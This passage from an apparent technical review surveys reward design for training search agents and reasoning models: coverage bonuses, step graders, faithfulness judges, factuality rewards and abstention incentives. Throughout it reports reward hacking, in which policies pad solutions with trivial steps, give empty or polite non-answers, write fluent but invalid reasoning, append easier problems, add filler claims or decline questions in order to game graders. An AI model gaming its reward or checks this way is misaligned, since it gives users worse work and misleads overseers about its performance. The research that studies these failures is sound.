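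This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the model that counted the flawed steps had also written the labels that trained the judge, so the agent may partly have learned that model's preferences. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 steps, its labels matched the originals for 81 per cent of them, but for only 56 per cent of the pure reasoning steps. Second, a reward based on answers doesn't necessarily produce more flawed routes than one based on judgements of evidence. ReasonRAG, which values steps by final answers, had an even lower share of flawed routes, 21.6 per cent, though the difference from PRO-Step wasn't statistically significant. ReasonRAG also favours short routes, which have fewer steps that could be flawed.

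PRO-Step also takes the final answer into account. Kim and colleagues trained only on pairs in which the preferred step led to a clearly better answer, so training never favored a careful step that led to a wrong answer over a lucky one that led to a correct answer.

A judge can also encourage an agent to rely on its memory. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus to the reward for the share of steps in which the agent rightly chose whether to search. To test a search, software gives the model the same query without documents. If the model reaches the same conclusion, the search counts as unnecessary. When the agent relies on memory, another model checks whether the agent's statement is true. Only rollouts with a correct answer and the right format earn the bonus.

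With a 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.2 to 67.2 per cent and cut unnecessary searches from 5.2 to 2.3 per cent of all searches. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain depended on the bonus's weight: accuracy was 59.3 per cent without the bonus, 64.1 with a weight of 0.4 and 62.5 with 0.6. These improvements help a user who wants a correct answer quickly. But the bonus treats a correct answer from memory as ideal and a search to confirm it as waste, which is the opposite of what a user who wants evidence would ask for.

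### Can the coverage bonus change which policy is best?

Researchers in reinforcement learning had studied bonuses for progress long before language models became search agents. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that guides learning without changing the goal. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential (Φ), which can represent how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives:

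bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount on later rewards, or 1 if there is none. Adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added bonus can make a worse policy earn the most reward.

The bonus is safe because its parts cancel. If γ is 1, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds the condition that every final state must have zero potential in tasks that end after a finite number of steps. All attempts from the same starting point then receive the same total bonus, however much progress they made.

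The coverage bonus meets the first requirement but not the second. Each search earns the coverage after it minus the coverage before it, as the formula requires. But a potential-based version would subtract the whole bonus when the agent answered, and Huang and colleagues let the agent keep it. Suppose one rollout has an answer F1 of 0.8 and no coverage, and another has an F1 of 0.6 and full coverage. The worse answer gets the higher reward, 0.85 against 0.80, so the bonus can change which policy is best. The query version doesn't subtract its bonus either, and it departs further from the formula by comparing each search with those in other rollouts.

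Huang and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 partly to limit such reversals. At that weight, an answer with an F1 of 1 always beats one with an F1 of 0. In their saved rollouts, the bonus reversed only 0.57 per cent of pairs with unequal answers when they used coverage with dependencies, and 1.49 per cent when they used answer match. The rollouts came from before the agent had trained with the whole-rollout bonus, so reversals could become more common once an agent has learned to pursue it.

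Meeting the condition would also remove much of the bonus's purpose. If the reward subtracted the agent's accumulated coverage when it answered, every rollout's total bonus would be zero, and the whole-rollout version would become ordinary answer-only training. Credit for single steps could still guide learning, and *PGPO* (2026) uses differences in estimated potential this way. But the best policy would be the same as under answer-only reward, so a correct answer from memory would remain as good as a researched one. A designer who wants the agent to prefer evidence has to change which policy is best and then make sure that the evidence score is worth pursuing.

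### Why paying wrong answers helped here and hurt in CaRR

The size of the bonus is unlikely to explain the different results. Zhang and colleagues gave evidence a weight of 0.3 in CaRR, close to Huang and colleagues' 0.25, and the weight cancels out anyway in a group where every answer is wrong. Which parts of a rollout get the credit matters more. CaRR's bonus applies to the whole rollout, so it can reinforce a wrong answer along with good research. But Huang and colleagues' whole-rollout version can do the same, and it still beat answer-only training by 1.4 points.

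A more likely explanation is that, when the answer is wrong, evidence coverage still measures progress towards the right answer, while CaRR's score can measure how well the agent has supported the wrong one. CaRR's judge checks each condition with the agent's own names filled in, so rollout D, which wrongly named Joseph Rotblat, gets half the evidence score for its page on his birthplace. Evidence coverage would give it nothing, because no page about Rotblat is on the marked route to Marie Curie.

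The tasks also differ. CaRR's agents ran much longer searches and got few right answers early in training, while Huang and colleagues' agents had at most four turns and searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Nobody has trained agents with both scores on the same questions, so it is unknown which of these differences matter more.

Marked passages are available here only because a program built the questions from known facts. Answer match doesn't need them and achieved almost three-quarters of the best version's gain, so it looks easier to use elsewhere. On the live web, however, an agent rewarded this way would get full credit for finding a leaked answer key.

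## Does grading reasoning steps make agents use what they read?

An agent trained with Huang and colleagues' bonus for retrieving marked passages learned to find more evidence, but not to answer better from the evidence it had. An agent can open the right page and then misread it, ignore it or answer from memory. Some designers therefore grade the reasoning that follows each search. The idea comes from mathematics, where researchers have for several years trained models to grade individual steps and have seen policies learn to game those graders.

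### Step labels in mathematics

In 2022, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* compared training models on grade-school maths problems using people's judgements of each solution's steps with training them using only the final answer. Both methods led to about the same number of right answers, and training on final answers needed far less labelling. But sound reasoning required either feedback on steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. The best system reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

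OpenAI collected step labels on a larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Annotators judged the correctness of each step in solutions written by a model. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*). A process reward model, or step grader, learns from such labels to score new steps. OpenAI used its grader to choose among many finished solutions to the same problem, which worked better than taking the most common answer.

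When a policy is trained against a grader, it can learn the grader's mistakes, which doesn't happen when the grader only chooses among finished solutions. The risk of learning these mistakes was one of DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding step graders when it trained DeepSeek-R1.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie later proved that learning from outcomes takes no more data than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. It also assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards, so both kinds of feedback describe the same goal. An answer-only reward for a search agent doesn't meet that condition if the designer also wants the agent to use its sources, because a right answer from memory gets the full reward. In that case,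 step grades change what the agent learns to do as well as how much data it needs.

### Three links in a search

Zhou and colleagues adapted step grading for search agents. They grade three links: from reasoning to the next query (think-search faithfulness), from search results to the reasoning about them (information-think) and from the last reasoning to the answer (think-answer). They call a link faithful if the two neighbouring pieces of text fit together. This is a weaker requirement than citation faithfulness, which requires that the answer depended on the source.

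Zhou and colleagues first audited published agents from the Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two links. For the third, software checked whether the answer appeared word for word in the reasoning just before it. The table gives percentages for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page.

| Agent | Right answers | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses results | Reasoning contains answer |
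|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch (base version) | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA-7B | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The four agents are within three points of each other in accuracy, but the share of their reasoning that uses the search results ranges from 16 to 59 per cent. The second agent had also earned reward for correct formatting. Zhou and colleagues read its rollouts and found that it often went from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had found. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of searches and had to answer.

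In one Search-R1 rollout, the agent had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. According to the first search result, the banker Walter Sachs was the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, which identifies her husband. The agent wrote that the results contained nothing about her husband, repeated its query and answered "partner", which was Walter's position at Goldman Sachs.

The audit shows that accurate agents can neglect their search results. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the same test on the models before training, so the audit doesn't establish whether answer-only training caused this.

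### A small reward for using the results

Calling Claude for every search during training would have been too slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 3.7 label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's rollouts, and used most of them to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce the same labels. On held-out examples, the Qwen model's labels matched Claude's 90 per cent of the time. One of the researchers also labelled 100 examples by hand. The Qwen model matched 91 of those labels, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 matched 85.

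Their training method, VERITAS, adds the grades to Search-R1's exact-match reward:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × use of results + 0.02 × answer present in reasoning

A right answer therefore counts 20 times as much as a perfect grade for using the results. Accuracy fell when either of the smaller weights went above 0.05. The researchers left out the link between reasoning and queries because they considered it already strong, although DeSA-7B is a clear exception in their audit.

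They also rewarded the agent only for right answers during the first pass through the training questions, then phased in the grades over the next half pass. The table compares Search-R1 with two agents that were graded on using results but not on whether the answer appeared in their reasoning. The figures are average percentages over seven question sets.

| | Search-R1 | Grade phased in | Grade from the start |
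|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 43.1 | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning uses results | 60.8 | 69.7 | 76.6 |

The gain in accuracy from the phased-in grade is small but probably not a fluke of one training run, since three runs with different random seeds scored 44.2, 44.6 and 44.5. The grade for the answer's presence seems unnecessary. The agent trained without it still included its answer in the preceding reasoning 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 for Search-R1, and an agent that earned this grade alone reached only 86.5.

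Zhou and colleagues' results for individual question sets don't fit well with their conclusion that more faithful reasoning leads to more right answers. On Natural Questions, the share of reasoning that used the search results rose from 76.2 to 93.3 per cent, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose by 4.2 points, the largest gain on any set, while use of search results barely changed (34.9 to 35.4 per cent). The version of Search-R1 with a format reward achieved most of that gain, although its reasoning used the search results only 19.0 per cent of the time.

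### Better reasoning or a better grade?

When the grade applied from the start instead of after the delay, the judge's scores were much higher and accuracy was lower. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest that the early grade stopped the agent from exploring other ways to reason. Their measurements do show a less varied policy, but the agent was still about as accurate as Search-R1. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the early grade looks better than the delayed one on both use of results (59.5 per cent compared with 35.4) and accuracy (42.9 per cent compared with 42.3). To know whether the agent was gaming the grade, someone would have to check whether it used its results more or had only learned to write what the judge accepts.

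The same doubt applies to the main result. The small judge that supplied the reward during training also later scored the trained agents' use of results. Zhou and colleagues stress that they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a separate judge, but they did so only in the audit of earlier agents, not for the agents they trained. This may matter because their own check found the small judge, whose training examples all came from Search-R1, less reliable on an agent with different habits. On Natural Questions rollouts from the version with a format reward, it approved 33.9 per cent of the reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 24.1 per cent, and the two agreed on only 73 per cent of cases. VERITAS also changes an agent's habits, in whatever direction raises the small judge's score.

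The judge's prompt is also looser than the definition behind it. The definition requires the reasoning to be a valid summary of the results or a valid deduction from them, but the judge only has to decide "whether the language model considers the retrieved information". In the Louisa Goldman rollout, the agent did consider the information, since it named Walter Sachs and his link to the Goldman family, but it missed what the information implied. A judge that followed the prompt literally could approve that reasoning, and an agent could satisfy such a judge by mentioning the results before writing what it would have written anyway.

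### Checking each sentence against evidence

Another approach is to check whether the reasoning agrees with the evidence. Li and Ng (2025) did this in *The Hallucination Dilemma* with a method called FSPO. They trained models to reason about questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages, so the models didn't have to search. A separate model, built to detect hallucinations, compared each sentence of the reasoning with the passages. A sentence scored 1 if the passages implied it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The total reward was the average sentence score, plus 1 if the answer was right.

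FSPO then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence:

| | Supported sentence | Contradicted sentence | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout above the group's average | reinforced | discouraged | reinforced |
| Rollout below the group's average | reinforced | discouraged | discouraged |

With this adjustment, a true statement no longer loses credit because of a mistake elsewhere in the rollout, as it can under GRPO. But FSPO reverses the sign of the advantage and keeps its size, so a supported sentence can get more credit in a failed rollout than in a successful one. If the failed rollout has an advantage of −1.5 and the successful one has +0.5, a supported sentence gets +1.5 in the failed rollout and +0.5 in the successful one.

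Li and Ng trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 of these questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. On HaluEval, where the model must tell a correct answer from a false one, its score rose from 48.0 to 83.0 per cent. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 38.2 to 58.4 per cent. Some of that improvement would have come from any reinforcement learning, but FSPO beat ordinary GRPO on HaluEval. It also did better than a version that added the sentence scores to the reward without adjusting the advantages, so directing the credit to particular sentences seems to have helped.

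These tests measure whether a model makes true statements, not whether it uses what it reads. If the model already knows that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and writes it down, FSPO rewards the sentence because the evidence implies it, even if the passage had no influence. VERITAS at least compares the reasoning with the results that came just before it. Neither method tests whether the model would have reasoned differently if it had read a different page.

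### Why adding up step scores invites padding

FSPO's average gives the model an incentive to add sentences that are easy to support, even if they don't make the rest of the response more accurate. If two sentences out of four are supported and the others are neutral, the average is 0.5. If the model also copies four sentences from the passages, the average rises to 6/8, or 0.75. Li and Ng found that FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's, so their model doesn't seem to have learned to do this much. Step graders in mathematics create the same incentive, and policies trained with them did exploit it.

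Suppose a grader scores each step from 0 to 1, and a solution has two good steps and one bad step. The policy could correct the bad step, or leave it and add six trivial steps that the grader scores highly, such as restating the question. It could also write a single harmless remark instead of a solution.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
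| Bad step corrected | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Six trivial steps added | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and six of 0.95 | 7.6 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| One harmless remark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, any step with a positive score raises it, so padding earns far more than correcting the mistake. If the reward is the average, a new step raises it whenever that step scores above the current average, and six trivial steps are just enough to earn more than the correction. Using the minimum removes the incentive to pad, because an added step can lower the lowest score but never raise it. A policy rewarded this way therefore benefits from taking fewer steps and writing things that are hard to fault, and the harmless remark earns more than the full correct solution.

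### Too many steps, one step or none

Rahman and colleagues saw a policy pad its solutions in this way. They built their step grader without human labels or reference answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, a majority vote decided whether each step was correct, and a smaller model learned to reproduce the verdicts. Graders trained on these votes were better at finding mistakes than graders trained on labels from a checker that could see the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker with the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and reject sound ones when it doesn't.

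One of the four rewards in the study gave 60 per cent of its weight to the grader's overall verdict and 40 per cent to the share of correct steps. The policy learned to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. If two steps are wrong in each version, the longer one earns only 0.02 more reward. But when every solution in a group gets the same verdict, GRPO can magnify that difference into a large advantage. This reward gave the worst test results of the four.

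Another of the rewards led the policy to do the opposite and begin putting its whole solution into a single step. This reward gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, so a correct step was worth 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the sum with the minimum directly in *Stop Summation*. They trained a grader on PRM800K and used it to train mathematics models. With the usual sum, each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of later steps. The grader tended to score planning highly, so the policy learned to discuss how it would solve a problem without solving it. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by the 80th the policy performed much worse than the starting model.

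Their alternative finds the lowest-scoring step in a solution, gives that score to it and every step before it, and gives nothing to the steps after it. With this rule, the policy learned about as well from the grader alone as from reference answers. But after about 270 updates, accuracy fell sharply while the grader's rewards kept rising. The policy was replying with a polite phrase unrelated to the problem, or with nothing. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. As the calculation suggests, a policy can keep its minimum score high by never attempting the difficult part.

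How soon this happens depends on the grader. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used the minimum rule with two graders that shared a base model and training solutions. One learned from human step labels. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigned to each step being correct or incorrect. The two performed almost identically when choosing the best of eight finished solutions, with average accuracies of 60.0 and 60.1 per cent.

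In reinforcement learning, every model the researchers tried learned to game the grader with human labels, one of them within 50 updates. With the unsupervised grader, two of the three models finished all 532 updates without any sign of gaming, while the third eventually learned to write one sensible step and stop. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't established why the unsupervised grader held up better. Their comparison shows that a grader can choose well among ordinary solutions and still fail quickly once a policy trains against it.

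### Fluent but invalid steps

A policy can also keep a normal number of steps but make them sound better than they are. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used families of step graders, Skywork and Qwen. Both correctly gave reworded solutions nearly the same score. Swapping the question for an unrelated one, with the solution unchanged, usually lowered Skywork's score sharply but mostly left Qwen's high. When false assumptions were inserted into the reasoning, Qwen's grader caught many of the altered solutions but gave others nearly the same score as before, and Skywork's penalties were generally weaker.

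Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, with a grader as the only source of reward. The reward rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent, so the grader was giving nearly full marks to solutions that were almost all wrong. The low accuracy alone is weak evidence against the grader, because a model this small would solve few of these problems under any reward. They attribute 43 per cent of the increase in reward to changes in style.

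The two graders led to different styles of reasoning. Skywork scores a solution by its last step, and policies trained on it produced elaborate but flawed reasoning. Qwen uses the lowest step score, and policies trained on it wrote very little, avoiding mistakes by leaving out substance.

### What reference answers can protect

Rahman and colleagues found that strict formatting rules prevented one extreme form of gaming. Without them, policies attempted the problem and then added a different one that they could solve. The grader gave full marks for the added problem, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers then allowed only one final answer, with nothing after it. Under this rule, their best grader, which explained its judgement of each step before giving an overall verdict, trained a better policy than reference answers did, averaging 47.4 per cent on six mathematics tests compared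 with 43.9. The reward in that run was the overall verdict alone. In a comparison on three of the tests, scores rose by about 3 points when the researchers also used the verdicts on steps, solely to withhold credit or blame from steps that didn't deserve it.

Cheng and colleagues instead gave the policy reference answers for a tenth of the problems. This prevented the empty replies and raised average accuracy over five tests to 53.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for a policy trained on reference answers for every problem. Nearly all of that lead came from one test, where the scores were 82.5 and 60.0 per cent, so the benefit for accuracy is less certain than the benefit for stability. Even with reference answers, when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed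 within five updates.

VERITAS trains a search agent on questions that all have reference answers. Perfect grades for both links add only 0.07 to the agent's reward, while a right answer adds 1, so the agent has nothing to gain from an empty reply. But when two rollouts reach the same answer, any difference in reward comes entirely from the grades, and an agent that mentions a page without using it can get as high a reward as one that used it.

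## What happens when unsupported claims are penalised?

VERITAS can rely on reference answers, but biographies and research summaries have none. Designers often score these texts by how many of their claims lack support, so a model can improve its score by getting more facts right or by stating fewer facts.

### Precision, detail and relevance

The simplest reward that penalises unsupported claims is precision, the share of an answer's claims that have support. Suppose a user asks for a biography of Marie Curie. An answer with one safe claim, that she was a scientist, scores 1, while an answer with ten informative claims, nine of them supported, scores 0.9. If these are the only two rollouts in the group, GRPO reinforces the first and discourages the second. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims corrects this, but it also rewards the model for adding true but irrelevant claims,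 such as facts about Warsaw.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into this second problem early on. When they asked who Leon Wildes is, their model identified Wildes as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The model answers from memory, and only the checker searches. The checker, VeriScore, splits the answer into claims, looks each one up on Google and uses a language model to judge whether the results support it. The reward has three terms:

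reward = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + detail weight × log(1 + supported claims) + relevance weight × preference

The preference is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. Badly formatted responses earn −1.

The extra 1 in the first term prevents division by zero, but it also changes which answer scores best. The table applies the formula to the Curie biography, with a detail weight of 0 and a relevance weight of 0.1. It assumes that the unpadded ten-claim answer is the only one the judge prefers to the original model's.

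| Answer | Supported claims | Plain precision | First term | First term plus relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten informative claims | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus ten facts about Warsaw | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus twenty facts about Warsaw | 29 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The first term already favours longer answers and padding. The relevance bonus outweighs ten irrelevant facts but not twenty.

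Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of the terms and tested it on six sets of questions that need long answers. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
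| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision wrote the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Rewarding relevance lowered precision by less than two points, and the model went from losing more comparisons than it won to winning slightly more than it lost. The problem returned with the larger weight on detail.

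When precision alone was rewarded, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, so the answers didn't become less informative here. The extra 1 in the formula may be the reason.

The researchers used VeriScore for both the reward and the test scores, although they ran it with different models in each case. Nobody checked the answers by hand, so some of the rise in precision could come from claims worded in ways that VeriScore tends to rate as supported.

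### The gains on a common test

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* independently reproduced this method and four others that train models to be more factual. The researchers applied each method to the same Llama model and compared the results with the original model on two sets of short questions, one set of biographies and one set of general requests for facts. No method was significantly better overall than the original model on any of the four sets. Chen and colleagues' method and another called FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points of accuracy, respectively, on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions.

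There were four exceptions. After the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, FAITH's precision on biographies was significantly higher than the untrained model's, but its biographies averaged three words. FAITH had learned to write so briefly by imitating short answers at an earlier stage, not from the reward. Chen and colleagues' method scored slightly but significantly better on a measure that combines filtered precision with the number of supported claims (0.342 compared with 0.325). That lead was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of claims needed for full marks from 20 to 23. The method also had significantly higher precision when they checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search. Finally, when the researchers repeated FactAlign's original test, the model that FactAlign's developers had trained beat its starting point by 2.7 points.

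The reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method was also much smaller than the original. It ran for 400 training steps, 11 per cent of the published number, and updated only a small set of added parameters. The average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. This suggests that the method does little with about a tenth of the training steps, but leaves open whether the full version works.

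The researchers found supported but irrelevant claims, which they call filler, in 36 per cent of this method's biographies. In one, the model wrote that it had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, described what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. That example comes from a first run without the relevance term, but the full reward also rose with the amount of filler.

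Training doesn't seem to have caused most of this filler, though. The other methods that wrote long answers produced it in up to 46 per cent of their biographies. By the study's counts, the untrained model averaged 1.4 irrelevant supported claims per biography, and 1.1 after training with Chen and colleagues' reward. On the general requests, the average rose from 4.0 to 4.4. Chen and colleagues' ablation, in which training ran to the end, is therefore better evidence that such a reward leads models to pad their answers.

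Filler also inflates measured precision, which fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers once filler was removed. These drops are upper bounds because the filter also removed claims that weren't filler. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, the filter was correct for 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed.

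### Very short answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a harsher rule. A long answer earns 1 if every claim in it has support and 0 otherwise. To discourage brevity, they subtract up to 0.2 from answers with little information.

The 0.2 deduction for a bare answer is too small to offset the risk of making more claims. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, a rich answer with 14 claims scores 0.49 on average, while a bare answer with three claims scores 0.66 (0.86 minus the deduction).

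The models became briefer. On questions about long documents supplied with the prompt, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from making 8.5 claims per answer to 4.2, while the share of claims that were supported rose from 83.6 to 93.1 per cent. On average, each answer lost about one unsupported claim and three supported ones. The result was much better on biographies written from memory, where the original model was usually wrong. The number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0, but the number of supported claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1.

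The share of biographies with no unsupported claims rose from 5 to 44 per cent. This figure overstates the model's performance, because refusals count as successes and the model refused about 30 per cent of the requests.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to discourage what they call an evasive strategy. The first gave a bonus when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. It did not increase the number of claims, and the researchers suspect the judge preferred short, accurate answers to long ones full of errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. It made answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy of the three remedies on all three tests.

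Penalties can also lead a model to replace one evasion with another. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with retrieved passages and rewarded the share of sentences in each answer that the passages supported. The table shows the results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

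| Training | Sentences with support | Text copied from passages | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Support reward, penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Support reward, penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

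With the plain reward, nearly every sentence had support because the model wrote about 14 words and copied most of them. Penalising copying stopped this, but the model then refused most questions.

Pham and colleagues had more success by changing what earns credit. In their method, a sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, it says more than the question does and the passages support it. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the other sentences written for that question, so a copied or empty sentence doesn't earn credit just for being in a good answer. They tested four models on five sets of questions. At the median, the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support fell by 38 per cent, and the number with support rose by 46 per cent. But two judge models rated the full answers about as good as the original models' answers.

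Another remedy is to decide in advance which facts a good answer should include. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia and make a checklist of the important ones it supports. Part of the reward depends on how much of the checklist a new answer covers, and part on the estimated truth of all the answer's claims. True facts that aren't on the checklist add nothing to the first part.

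On a set of Wikipedia-based questions, rewarding only truth raised a 14-billion-parameter model's precision from 43.5 to 72.4 per cent but cut recall, a measure based on the number of supported claims, from 66.1 to 36.9. Rewarding only the checklist barely changed either measure. Rewarding both raised precision to 55.2 per cent and recall to 68.1. On a different set of questions, a judge preferred the answers of the model trained with both rewards to the original model's 95 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the model rewarded only for truth. But the checklist contains only facts the original model could already state, so outside evidence would be needed to reward a search agent for finding something new.

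### When does it pay to decline?

The simplest way to avoid an unsupported claim is to answer "I don't know". An exact-match reward gives that answer zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter search agent. They took the evidence needed to answer a set of questions out of the searchable collection and told the agent that it could abstain. The agent abstained on 47 per cent of these questions before training, and on between 3 and 14 per cent after 100 steps of exact-match training.

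A designer can make abstention worthwhile by rewarding it or by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and abstaining earns r, then an agent whose chance of being right is p should answer when:

p > (r + c) ÷ (1 + c)

The table gives the break-even chance for several published rewards. *TIAR* (2026) starts from the reward that gives −1 for a wrong answer, and objects that this reward applies the same 50 per cent threshold to easy and hard questions. KnowRL is one of the five methods in the reproduction study, and the table includes only the correctness part of its reward. A right answer there earns 2, so the break-even point is where 3p − 1 equals 1.

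| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Starting point for *TIAR* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |

*TIAR* makes the reward for abstaining depend on how often the model's attempts at the question succeed. The reward is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

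Models quickly learn to abstain. In Wang and colleagues' training, wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 steps, while right answers became much more common only later. The habit can also depend on an explicit instruction. In one experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model didn't recognize any of the unanswerable questions.

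The reproduction study shows that a model can score higher on a test by declining more questions, even if it gives fewer right answers. KnowRL's published model scored 5.7 per cent on 500 short factual questions, up from 2.0 per cent before training, but the score counts only the questions that the model answers. The share it declined rose from 10 to 93 per cent and its number of right answers fell from nine to two, so the higher score does not show greater knowledge. Declining was the better strategy under KnowRL's reward because the model was so rarely right.

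Some models abstain far more often than the penalty for wrong answers justifies. When Yang and colleagues deducted 0.1 for a wrong answer, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of success was above 9 per cent. Under standard GRPO, the agent abstained on 61 to 79 per cent of answerable questions within 50 steps. This fits their proof that the size of the penalty has no effect under GRPO in groups without a right answer. If a group of 16 has 15 wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is about +3.9 however small the penalty is. Yang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

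### Rewarding abstention according to difficulty

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable amount for declining. They first tried fixed amounts for declining. A reward of 0.05 made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with no earlier training in search decline 99.9 per cent of questions. Without that reward, the model had answered 49 per cent correctly.

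The researchers attribute the collapse to laziness, since declining is much easier than searching. The cancellation proved by Yang and colleagues probably contributed. In a group of 16 with at least one right answer, the mean reward is above 0.05, so GRPO discourages declining. Only groups without a right answer can reinforce declining, and in those groups a reward of 0.05 has the same effect as a reward of 0.9.

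Zhang and colleagues therefore set the reward separately for each question. They first measure how often a model trained without an option to decline gets the question right. Call this rate p, with a minimum of 0.05. The basic reward for declining is:

1 − p^γ

γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and lower values make declining less attractive. Because a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward for declining is also the chance of success above which answering pays.

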